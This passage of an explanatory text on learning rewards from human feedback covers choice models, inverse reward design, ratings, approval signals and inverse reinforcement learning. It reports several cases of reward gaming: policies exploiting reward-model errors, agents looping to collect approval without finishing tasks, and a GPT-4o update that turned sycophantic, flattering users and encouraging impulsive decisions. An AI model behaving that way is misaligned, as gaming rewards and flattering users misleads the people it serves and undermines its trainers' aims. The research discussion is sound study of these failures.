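Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from an idea of the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed that people don't search for the best possible option but settle for one that is good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best return by an average of $\varepsilon$. Many patterns of choice have the same average, so the derivation picks the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. This avoids assuming anything else about the person. The problem is to find the probabilities $p(c)$ that

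$$\text{maximise}\;-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_c p(c)R(\psi(c))=\max_c R(\psi(c))-\varepsilon$$

The solution has $\log p(c)=\beta R(\psi(c))+\text{constant}$. Taking exponentials gives the choice formula, where $\beta$ is set so that the average shortfall equals $\varepsilon$. With two options whose returns differ by 1, a shortfall of 0.5 gives $\beta=0$, 0.27 gives $\beta=1$, and 0.05 gives $\beta=3$.

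Jeon and colleagues conclude that settling for good enough and being Boltzmann-rational are equivalent. This holds within a single choice set, but not across several if $\beta$ stays fixed, as it does in most methods. A person with $\beta=1$ loses 0.27 reward on average when two options differ in reward by 1, but only 0.03 when they differ by 5. $\beta$ would have to change from one decision to the next to model someone who always settles for the same average shortfall.

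The formula comes from psychology. In his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. It follows that each option has a strength and that, as the website Decision Science News puts it, the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths.

To get from strengths to exponentials, Pitis also assumes that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their value. Suppose an advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by some number $k$. If the first option is 1 better than the second, and the second is 1 better than the third, the odds of the first against the third must be $k\times k=k^2$. An advantage of 3 multiplies the odds by $k^3$, and so on, so the odds grow exponentially as the advantage increases, where $k=e^{\beta}$.

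The argument needs a third option. With only two, Pitis notes, any rule in which the odds rise with the difference would satisfy Luce's condition. Comparisons are the most common feedback for language models, and they are exactly the case in which this argument doesn't require the exponential. For two options the formula becomes

$$P(\tau_1\text{ preferred to }\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\,[R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)]\right)}$$

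This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) traces it to a 1928 paper by Zermelo and notes its close relation to the Elo ratings used in chess. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the main uses of paired-comparison methods.

Luce's condition fails when options are near-copies of each other. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which paraphrase one another. The formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91 percent, although there are only two distinct answers. One remedy is to group similar options and choose between the groups first. Pitis presents the formula as a standard for how artificial agents should choose, so the proof is not evidence that people choose this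 way.

### The recipe applied to eight kinds of feedback

To model a new kind of feedback, a researcher has to list the options and decide what each stands for. The formula then gives the likelihood. The table adapts the options and interpretations Jeon and colleagues chose.

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes on the screen | Each route stands for itself |
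| Demonstration | Every route the person could have driven | Each route stands for itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given at that moment | The robot's planned route, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | Pressing: the route so far, then standing still. Leaving it: the planned route |
| Language | Every instruction that would make sense for the task | All routes that fit the instruction, each equally likely |
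| Approval | "Good" or "bad" | "Good": the route the robot took. "Bad": the route the person expected |
| Hand-written proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the environment the designer had in mind |
| State of a room people have lived in | Every state the room could be in | All the past behaviour that would have led to that state, each equally likely |

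### Treating a hand-written reward as evidence

The proxy reward in the table is a reward function that a designer has written down but may have got wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should treat it as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it. They assume that designers test their rewards in some training environment and tend to write ones that produce good behaviour there. The written reward is therefore useful evidence of what the designer wants in situations that came up in training, but provides little evidence about other situations.

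Suppose the designer of the rug-crossing robot worked in a room without a rug, and wrote a reward of −0.5 per step and +5 for reaching the far side. There, the written reward produces the same behaviour whether or not the designer minds wheels on rugs, so the designer is equally likely to write it under A and B. A robot that later meets a rug should still give each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. If it took the written reward literally, it would drive straight over the rug.

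The uncertain robot still needs a rule for choosing a route. Averaged over the two hypotheses, the route over the rug returns $(1+3)/2=2$, the same as the detour, so the average doesn't favor either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case instead. The worst case is 1 for the route over the rug and 2 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

In a simulated test of this idea, the designer wrote a reward for grid maps made of dirt and grass, and the robot then had to cross maps on which 5 percent of the squares were lava. Robots that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted drove into lava less often than robots that took it literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the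 target.

The choice formula takes a lot of computation because its denominator covers every reward the designer might have written, and finding the behaviour each one produces requires solving a planning problem. One shortcut is to solve the training task with the written reward, record the resulting behaviour and treat it as if the designer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

The caution also makes the robot avoid good things its designer never considered, such as a pot of gold, along with bad ones such as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer follow-up questions. They didn't test the method on human designers, and their model assumes that a designer's mistakes are random, not systematic. In a follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot treats each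 one as independent evidence about the same true reward.

### Reading the state of a room

A robot can learn something about people's preferences before anyone gives it feedback. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. If an unbroken vase stands in the middle of a busy room, the people who live there have probably been walking around it.

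To turn this into a likelihood, they add up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state $s$:

$$P(s\mid R)=\sum_{\tau\text{ ending in }s}P(\tau\mid R)$$

Suppose shoes leave marks on the rug, and the owner has crossed the room three times since last cleaning the rug. If the rug is spotless, the owner must have gone around it each time. If the owner's crossings have the same returns as the robot's, with $\beta=1$, three detours have a probability of $0.73^3=0.39$ under A and $0.27^3=0.02$ under B, which raises the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.95. If the owner has just moved in and never crossed the room, the clean rug is no evidence for A or B.

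Shah and colleagues tried this in small grid worlds, combining the inferred reward with an incomplete one from the designer. In one world, a toy train ran around a track. A simpler method that penalised any change to the room broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. Their algorithm inferred that the person wanted the train intact but didn't care where it was. In another world, the designer's reward was zero everywhere, and the robot inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more.

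The algorithm failed when the vase was nowhere near the route the person would have taken. An intact vase then revealed nothing about the person's preferences, and the robot broke it. The algorithm did better when it didn't know where the person had started, because it considered pasts in which the vase would have been in the way. It also needs a good guess at how long the person has been there. If the guess is too short, the state of the room reveals little. If it is too long, finding only two apples after all that time suggests that the person doesn't much care for apples.

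These experiments relied on hand-made features and an exact model of how the world responds to actions. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended the method to simulated robots with too many possible pasts to list. They trained neural networks to work backwards from the present state to the actions that probably led to it. In some cases the system could imitate a skill, such as balancing a two-legged "cheetah" on its front leg, from a single snapshot of it. The method still needed a simulator. Lindner and colleagues also point out a limit that better computation won't remove. If a room is messy because its owner is too busy to clean it, the mess doesn't reveal how clean they would like it to be.

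### What the formalism leaves to the researcher

Jeon and colleagues offer a recipe for writing likelihoods but say it won't suit every kind of feedback. The recipe doesn't specify the options the person chooses among. When these are implicit, the researcher has to guess them, and a wrong guess can lead the robot to learn the wrong reward.

Jeon and colleagues also changed the original methods for several rows of the table. Griffith and colleagues read "right" and "wrong" as labels on the best action. Jeon and colleagues turn them into a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected, citing the finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that people judge an agent relative to how it usually behaves. For the state of a room, Jeon and colleagues average the returns of the possible pasts before taking the exponential, whereas Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of those pasts,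 which generally gives a different answer. For off switches, Jeon and colleagues extend a game with a single decision to a robot that acts over many steps. Baur and colleagues simulate stops without a two-way choice. In their simulation, the chance of a stop at each step depends on how much return the robot has lost so far compared with the best behaviour.

Some choice sets are too big to use directly. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that demonstrations and some other types of feedback can require an infinite choice set. Even a robot with four possible moves and 20 steps has about 1.1 trillion action sequences. A common solution, which Larian and colleagues use, is to treat a demonstration as a series of small choices. At each step the person picks one of the four moves, and the formula uses each move's action value instead of a whole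 route's return.

Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper by Jeon and colleagues, raised further objections. One asked how well the choice formula fits real human behaviour, since all the inferences depend on it, and what happens when $\beta$ is wrong. Another complained that the framework ignored the effort of giving feedback, since people can easily demonstrate driving a car but would find it easier to judge a helicopter flight than to fly one. A third doubted that every route consistent with an instruction should count equally, because "prefer to avoid water" ranks routes without forbidding any. That reviewer also wondered whether researchers had kept separate methods for each type of feedback because the shared form was often inefficient.

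A fourth reviewer said that the best formalisms, like the periodic table, show where something new should be found, but that this one had revealed no new method. That reviewer recommended acceptance after Jeon and colleagues added experiments, including one in which the robot also learns from which type of feedback a person chooses to give. The people in those experiments were simulated to follow the choice formula, so the results did not answer the first reviewer's question about real behaviour. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that real people do not follow the formula for any single true reward, because their feedback also depends on their biases, beliefs and passing states of mind.

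## Ratings and approval signals

A person giving a rating judges one piece of behaviour on its own, for example by choosing a number of stars or pressing a "good" button. The choice formula doesn't fit ratings neatly, because the person hasn't picked one piece of behaviour over another. Most rating methods instead train the reward model to reproduce the score.

Ratings have some advantages over comparisons. A person who compares two terrible drives can only say which is less terrible, whereas ratings can mark both as bad. A rating also doesn't require a second, comparable drive. A scale with several grades gives some idea of how much better one drive is than another. How much of this information the reward model learns depends on the training target.

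### From a score to a training target

The simplest target is the score itself. Metz and colleagues use ratings from 1 to 10 and adjust the reward model to minimise the squared difference between each score $v_i$ and the sum of the predicted rewards in the clip $\tau_i$:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(v_i-\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\hat R(s,a)\Big)^2$$

Suppose a 50-step clip scores 8 and the model currently predicts a reward of 0.1 for every step. The predicted total is 5, so the squared error is 9, and training raises the rewards until the total is closer to 8. Because one score doesn't show which of the 50 steps earned it, training needs many clips to separate good steps from bad ones. If clips that include steps on a rug keep scoring lower, training can reduce the error by lowering the predicted reward for those steps.

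Regression assumes that a 4 is as far above a 3 as a 2 is above a 1, which the person may not have meant. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the ratings as classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and gives each class a range of predicted returns.

1. They rescale the predicted returns so that the worst clip in the data has 0 and the best has 1.
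2. They place the boundaries so that each band holds as many clips as the person put in that class. If the person called four clips bad, four neutral and two good, the first boundary lies halfway between the fourth and fifth lowest predicted returns, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth.
3. They turn a clip's rescaled return $\tilde R$ into a probability for each class $i$, whose band runs from $B_i$ to $B_{i+1}$:

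$$P(i)=\frac{\exp\left(-k(\tilde R-B_i)(\tilde R-B_{i+1})\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(-k(\tilde R-B_j)(\tilde R-B_{j+1})\right)}$$

4. They adjust the reward model to make the person's actual ratings as probable as possible.

The product in the exponent is negative only for the class whose band contains the return, so that class gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ reflects how consistent the labels are, much as $\beta$ does in the choice formula. With boundaries at 0.4 and 0.8, a clip with a return of 0.6 has a 67 percent chance of being called neutral when $k=10$ and a 97 percent chance when $k=30$.

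*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that this kind of loss ignores the order of the classes, although a rating of 3 should count as closer to 4 than to 1. It adds regression to use that order. The objection is right about classification in general but too strong for this formula, because the bands lie in order along a single scale. With the same boundaries and $k=10$, the loss for a clip the person called good is about 1.6 if its predicted return is 0.6, and about 5.4 if it is 0.2.

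A more serious problem is that training pushes all "neutral" clips towards the same return, even if some are better than others, because the loss for the middle classes is lowest near the centre of the band. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, prove that the person's true reward function may therefore not minimise the loss, even when the ratings contain no mistakes.

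Their alternative, R4, draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return and compares the ranks with the ratings. If the model ranks a bad clip above a neutral one but ranks the good one correctly, two clips are each one rank off, and the loss is $(1+1+0)/3=0.67$. Training uses a smoothed version of ranking because ordinary ranks change in jumps and provide no useful gradient. If the ratings contain no errors, the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that place every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one.

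R4 uses the order of the ratings but not the distances between them. In effect, it turns the ratings into many comparisons. The ten clips above contain 32 pairs with different ratings, and the person never had to compare two clips directly.

### Scales that differ between people and drift over time

Suppose a harsh rater gives the detour 3 stars and the drive over the rug 1, while a generous rater gives them 5 and 4. Both prefer the detour. If the harsh rater sees only detours and the generous one sees only drives over the rug, the pooled data contain 3s for detours and 4s for drives over the rug, and a reward function fitted by regression scores driving over the rug higher. The same can happen with a single rater who becomes stricter as the robot improves.

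Real raters use rating classes differently. When Kharyal and colleagues let eight people choose how many classes to use, they chose between 4 and 12, and some put only one clip in a class. White and colleagues warn that tiredness and lapses of attention can make one person's ratings inconsistent, and that very uneven class sizes can harm reward learning. Their boundary rule helps with a rater who rarely says "good", because the "good" band shrinks to match, but it can't help when a rater changes what they mean by "good" halfway through the data.

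In simulated training runs, Kharyal and colleagues let the rating scale change as the agent improves. Early on, when nearly everything the agent does is poor, the scale has separate classes for different degrees of poor behaviour. Later, these merge into one low class and new classes appear at the top.

### Drawing a curve over a recording

When a long recording has only a single score, the model has to infer which moments were good. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) instead had people draw a curve as they moved through a video of a robot arm. The curve shows how close the robot is to finishing its task at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a green zone at the top for moments when the task is complete. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

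Annotators agreed well on which moments in a recording were better, but often used different overall scales. The researchers therefore trained the reward model on pairs of frames from the same recording instead of fitting the curve's absolute values. If the annotator's curve is more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, the model's reward must be at least 0.1 higher there. A separate term pushes the reward above 0.9 for frames the annotator marked as successful and below 0.7 for the rest, which gives all recordings a common reference point.

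The reward model then labelled a large store of old recordings, most of them unannotated and many from other tasks. For stacking a green object on a red one, people sketched 1,201 of about 38,000 recordings. A policy trained only on stored data stacked familiar objects in 60 percent of trials and unfamiliar objects in 40 percent. When trained on stacking recordings alone, it almost always failed.

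Early reward models gave high rewards to some undesired behaviour, and the policy learned to exploit these errors, which Cabi and colleagues call delusions. Annotators sketched progress curves for recordings of the exploit, and the researchers retrained the model, usually two or three times per task. They note that sketching suits tasks with steady progress towards a goal. A progress curve would be hard to draw for walking, which repeats the same movements, or for a task where the right speed varies.

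### Why approval should not be added up

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, but people don't think about a total when they give approval. When someone says "good" to an agent that steps towards a door, they mean that the step was right, and ten such steps are not ten times as valuable as reaching the door in one. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied what happens when an agent maximises the total anyway.

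People tend to give more positive than negative feedback when they train agents. In data from 46 trainers of Tetris and mountain-car agents, 45 gave more positive feedback in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines per game gave more praise than criticism.

Suppose an agent is two steps from a goal that ends the task, with a discount factor of 0.9. The trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. Finishing earns $1+0.9=1.9$. Stepping forward and back for ever earns

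$$1-0.5(0.9)+0.9^2-0.5(0.9)^3+\dots=\frac{1-0.45}{1-0.81}\approx 2.9$$

The agent that maximises this sum never reaches the goal, even though the trainer praised every step towards it and criticised every step away. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. The trainer could break this one by raising the penalty for a backward step to about 0.71. Without discounting, the penalty would have to be at least as large as the praise, as it is in potential-based shaping.

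Star ratings can cause the same trouble. If the predicted rewards in a 50-step clip add up to a score between 1 and 10, the average reward per step is between 0.02 and 0.2, so even the worst behaviour accumulates reward for as long as it continues. This was less of a risk for the robot arm in the sketching experiments, because its recordings ran for a fixed 20 seconds unless a safety stop cut them short. The arm therefore got the most reward by finishing early and staying finished. If success had ended the episode, the arm might have got more reward by hovering just short of it.

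The agent in the example avoids the loop if it looks only one step ahead, as TAMER does. With a discount factor of zero, it compares +1 with −0.5 at each position and always moves forward. Another remedy is to treat the task as continuing, so that reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start instead of ending the episode. The agent can then collect +1 at every step indefinitely, for a discounted total of $1/(1-0.9)=10$, compared with 2.9 for the loop.

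Knox and Stone tested these remedies in six experiments, four of them new user studies. In the first experiment, they took models of approval from 19 of the earlier mountain-car trainers and had a reinforcement learning algorithm maximise each one at different discount factors. With no discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. These agents collected more predicted approval than agents that reached the goal.

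In the user studies, online participants pressed keys to reward or punish a simulated robot as they taught it to find water in a grid world with 30 positions. The robot ran VI-TAMER, which learns a model of the trainer's approval and treats it as a reward function. The algorithm recalculates the long-term value of every position about 40 times per move. This makes the robot very good at maximising predicted approval, so its failures at the task come from the objective rather than the planning.

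When reaching the water ended the episode, success fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 trainers, 35 created at least one positive circuit, including half of those who gave mostly negative feedback. Some trainers tried to adapt, and one whose robot used a discount factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

In the continuing version, success was about equally high at every discount factor below 1, but far-sighted robots were better at finding another route. When the researchers blocked the usual path for robots that had mastered the task, 9 of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99 still found the water, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values.

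This success relied on a world small enough for the robot to update every position. When it mainly updated positions near its own, as algorithms for larger problems usually do, the median number of steps before it first found the water rose from 70 to 250. Knox and Stone again suspect that the positive bias is the cause. Positions where the robot has been praised look better than unvisited ones, which start at zero, so it stays where it has already been.

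Subtracting a constant until all feedback is negative would remove the circuits but would also make the agent hurry towards any ending, including a bad one. The last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water, and the continuing version with full recalculation again did best. Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning for practical use and regard far-sighted learning as a research goal.

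### Approval compared with what the person expected

Adding up approval signals is also misleading because people judge an action relative to the agent's usual behaviour, as MacGlashan and colleagues found with their virtual dog. COACH uses this relative feedback to adjust a policy, but a system can also learn a reward from it.

Jeon and colleagues make this possible by proposing that approval be read as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected. "Bad" then means the expected behaviour would have been better, and the two-option choice formula gives the probability that the person says each word.

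Suppose the robot drives over the rug and the owner says "good". Suppose also that $\beta=1$ and that hypotheses A (the owner minds wheels on the rug) and B (the owner doesn't) have equal prior probability. The conclusion the robot should draw depends on what the owner expected to see.

| Expected behaviour | Chance of "good" under A | Chance of "good" under B | New belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
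| The detour | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| The same drive over the rug | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Six steps of wandering that never reach the far side | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An owner used to a robot that usually fails will praise almost any successful crossing, so the praise contains almost no information about the rug. Regression on that praise would still raise the estimated reward for stepping on the rug. A system could instead compare the robot's behaviour with what the owner expected, but nobody records that expectation, so the system has to guess it, perhaps from what the robot did recently.

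People's approval also seems to reflect more than a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. COACH assumes that people report an action's advantage over the current policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses the fact that these advantages average zero over the agent's own choices. A trainer who reported them exactly would therefore give as much criticism as praise in the long run, but nearly all the trainers in Knox and Stone's earlier work gave more praise than criticism. They may have been judging the agent against its past performance or encouraging it.

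### Ratings tested against comparisons

White and colleagues had 20 people with no prior experience of the tasks train simulated robots in two half-hour sessions, one with ratings and one with comparisons. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people rated them as either "good" or "bad". People gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons. Each comparison covers two clips, so they got through more clips per minute when comparing.

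On the two tasks with a known score, agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Participants found comparing more demanding and discouraging than rating, though they liked the two methods equally. The study used only two rating classes, equivalent to yes or no, so it provides little evidence about whether finer grades help. One of the researchers tested finer grades separately on a simulated cheetah, with three runs per setting, and got better results with three to seven classes than with two or eight.

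R4 did better against comparisons, but in simulation, where a program generated the feedback from each task's own score. It reached significantly higher final returns than three comparison methods and White and colleagues' method in four of six tasks. All methods received the same number of answers, so those using comparisons covered twice as many clips. Because the program was perfectly consistent, the simulation left out the main weakness of ratings, which is that people's scales differ and drift.

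Kharyal and colleagues did run a study with the eight people who chose their own number of classes. R4 outperformed the band method in both tasks using their ratings, and the participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. None of them gave comparisons, however, so the study can't show whether ratings or comparisons work better with real people. Tests with people are often missing in this field. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review that found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the comparison-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on people other than themselves.

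### Thumbs up and thumbs down in chatbots

Chatbot companies collect approval signals on a far larger scale, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

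OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that increased sycophancy. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and believes that the update's changes together weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

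OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. Because such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, a model trained to earn those ratings can be expected to do well, so the trial was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for it at the time.

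In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Unlike TAMER's trainers, chatbot users often can't foresee the consequences of an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit their job may click thumbs-up long before they find out whether the advice was good.

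After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

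## Demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning

A rating shows whether a crossing was good, but not how to make a better one. An owner who drives the robot around the rug shows it a complete route. A learning system can use that route in two ways.

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy the owner's actions, with the situation at each moment of the drive as the input and the owner's action as the label. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would make the drive a sensible choice, then trains a policy to maximise it.

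Cloning is simpler, but its mistakes compound. If the cloned robot drifts off the owner's route, it has no examples to copy there, and its next mistake is likely to be bigger. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a bound on cloning's regret (the return it loses compared with the best policy) that grows with the square of the number of steps. A route twice as long has twice as many places to go wrong, and each early mistake can spoil twice as many later steps.

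A reward also applies in situations the demonstrator never faced. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where retracing an expert's path is useless because the traffic differs every time.

### Why a reward of zero fits every demonstration

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace the problem back to 1964, when Kalman posed it for control systems. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first stated it for Markov decision processes. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the learner knows which action $a_1$ the expert takes in each state $s$. That action is the best one if it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action $a$ leads to:

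$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_1)\,V(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Here $V(s')$ is the expected return from state $s'$ if the agent follows the expert's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition from the definition of an optimal policy. The reward for being in $s$ cancels because it is the same whichever action comes next. Each value $V(s')$ is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the inequalities are linear, and standard software can find rewards that satisfy them.

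In the rug example, let $w_s$ be the reward for each step, $w_r$ the extra reward for each step on the rug, and $w_g$ the reward for reaching the far side. The owner chose the detour over driving across the rug or staying put, which gives two inequalities:

$$6w_s+w_g\ge 4w_s+2w_r+w_g\qquad\text{and}\qquad 6w_s+w_g\ge 0$$

The weights under hypothesis A, in which the owner minds wheels on the rug, are −0.5, −1 and 5, and they satisfy both inequalities. Weights of 0, 0 and 0 also satisfy them, because every route then returns zero and the owner's route is as good as any other. More demonstrations can't rule out the zero weights, which satisfy every inequality of this kind.

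Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Their method prefers the reward under which the expert's actions beat the next-best actions by the largest total margin, minus a penalty for large rewards. The result is a reward function that a new agent can use, but it depends on the rule as well as the evidence. (Other ambiguities remain even after excluding zero.)

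### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng showed that a robot can do as well as the expert without determining which reward is right. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "on the rug". The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $w$ is the vector of unknown weights and $\mu(\pi)$ is the vector of feature expectations, meaning the average discounted total of each feature under the policy. Without discounting, the detour's feature expectations are (6, 0, 1), for 6 steps, 0 rug steps and 1 arrival. Driving over the rug gives (4, 2, 1), and staying put gives (0, 0, 0).

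If the robot's feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$, its return is also within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for any weights of length at most 1:

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The algorithm works towards such a match.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
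3. Stop if that margin is smaller than $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, an engineer can pick one policy from the collection, or the robot can pick one at random before each trip, with probabilities that bring its average features closest to the expert's.

Suppose the robot starts with the policy of staying put. The weights with the widest margin are proportional to the difference between (6, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), so they reward the robot for every step it takes. The detour scores 37 points on those weights, against 25 for the rug and 0 for staying put. The robot therefore takes the detour, which matches the owner exactly, and the algorithm stops. But the learned reward function favours long drives and gives the rug no weight. In a room with more routes, it would favour driving in circles. Abbeel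 and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, and their guarantee covers only the policy.

They also show how many demonstrations are enough for the guarantee. With three features, about 2,900 demonstrations are enough to come within a tenth of the largest possible return with 95 percent probability. This is a worst-case figure, and a real task may need far fewer.

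### Letting the expert make mistakes

A reward of zero is no longer a good answer once the model allows for mistakes. If every reward is zero, a person who picks better options more often should pick all three routes equally often, so the detour has a probability of 33 percent. Under hypothesis A, with a rationality coefficient of $\beta=1$, its probability is 67 percent. Three detours in a row are therefore about eight times as probable under A as under a reward of zero.

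Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this idea into Bayes' rule. They give each demonstrated action a probability that grows exponentially with its action value:

$$P(a\mid s,R)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,Q^*(s,a;R)\right)$$

Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by a prior over rewards, gives a relative probability for every reward function. The method doesn't require a complete policy or a faultless expert. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that Ng and Russell's method is a special case. Given a complete policy from a faultless expert, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a prior in which most states are likely to have a reward near zero.

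The result is a reusable belief about the reward. The robot can average the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and plan for the average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this minimises the expected loss. If the robot gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.73, for example, the average penalty for a rug step is 0.73. Driving over the rug then returns 1.54 and the detour returns 2, so the robot takes the detour.

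### One step of maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem that many mixtures of routes can have the same average features. They choose the mixture with the highest entropy, so that it favours no route more than the features require. The probability of a route $\tau$ with feature counts $f_\tau$ is then

$$P(\tau\mid w)=\frac{\exp(w\cdot f_\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp(w\cdot f_{\tau'})}$$

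This is the formula for reward-rational choice with every possible route as an option and $\beta$ absorbed into the weights. To make the demonstrations as probable as possible, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_w L=f_{\text{demonstrated}}-\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid w)f_\tau$$

A weight goes up if the demonstrations contain more of its feature than the model expects, and down if they contain less.

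Suppose the robot starts from hypothesis B, under which the rug carries no penalty, and learns only the rug weight.

| Option | Return under B | Exponential | Probability | Rug steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the rug | 3 | 20.09 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Around the rug | 2 | 7.39 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Stay put | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 |

The expected number of rug steps under the model is $0.7055\times 2=1.41$, but the owner's drive has none. The algorithm therefore lowers the rug weight by 1.41 times the step size. With a step size of 0.5, the weight falls from 0 to −0.71, and the return for driving over the rug falls to 1.59. The detour's probability rises from 26 to 56 percent. The expected number of rug steps falls to 0.74, so the next adjustment is about half as large.

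If every demonstration is a detour, the weight keeps falling in ever smaller steps, because the model always gives some probability to crossing the rug. A penalty on large weights stops this, as do occasional mistakes by the owner. If the owner cuts across the rug one time in ten, the weight settles at about −1.5, where the model crosses as often as the owner does.

The example fixed the other two weights for simplicity. If the algorithm learned them as well, the weight for each step would rise, because the owner took 6 steps, more than the 4.4 expected under the model. One drive isn't enough to determine whether the owner dislikes rugs or likes driving. Demonstrations in which the owner takes a short route when no rug is in the way would help distinguish these explanations.

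Ziebart and colleagues compare whole routes, whereas Ramachandran and Amir compare actions one at a time. Suppose three routes to a destination have equal rewards, but two of them share a road before splitting. Comparing actions at each junction gives the separate route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each, while comparing whole routes gives each a third. The whole-route formula is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

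They tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its types of road, speeds, lanes and turns. The model learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, its most likely route shared 79 percent of the distance with the real one, compared with 72 percent for a model that always chose the fastest route. The step-by-step model reached 78 percent, so most of the improvement came from learning drivers' preferences and little from comparing whole routes.

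### The cost of solving the task inside the loop

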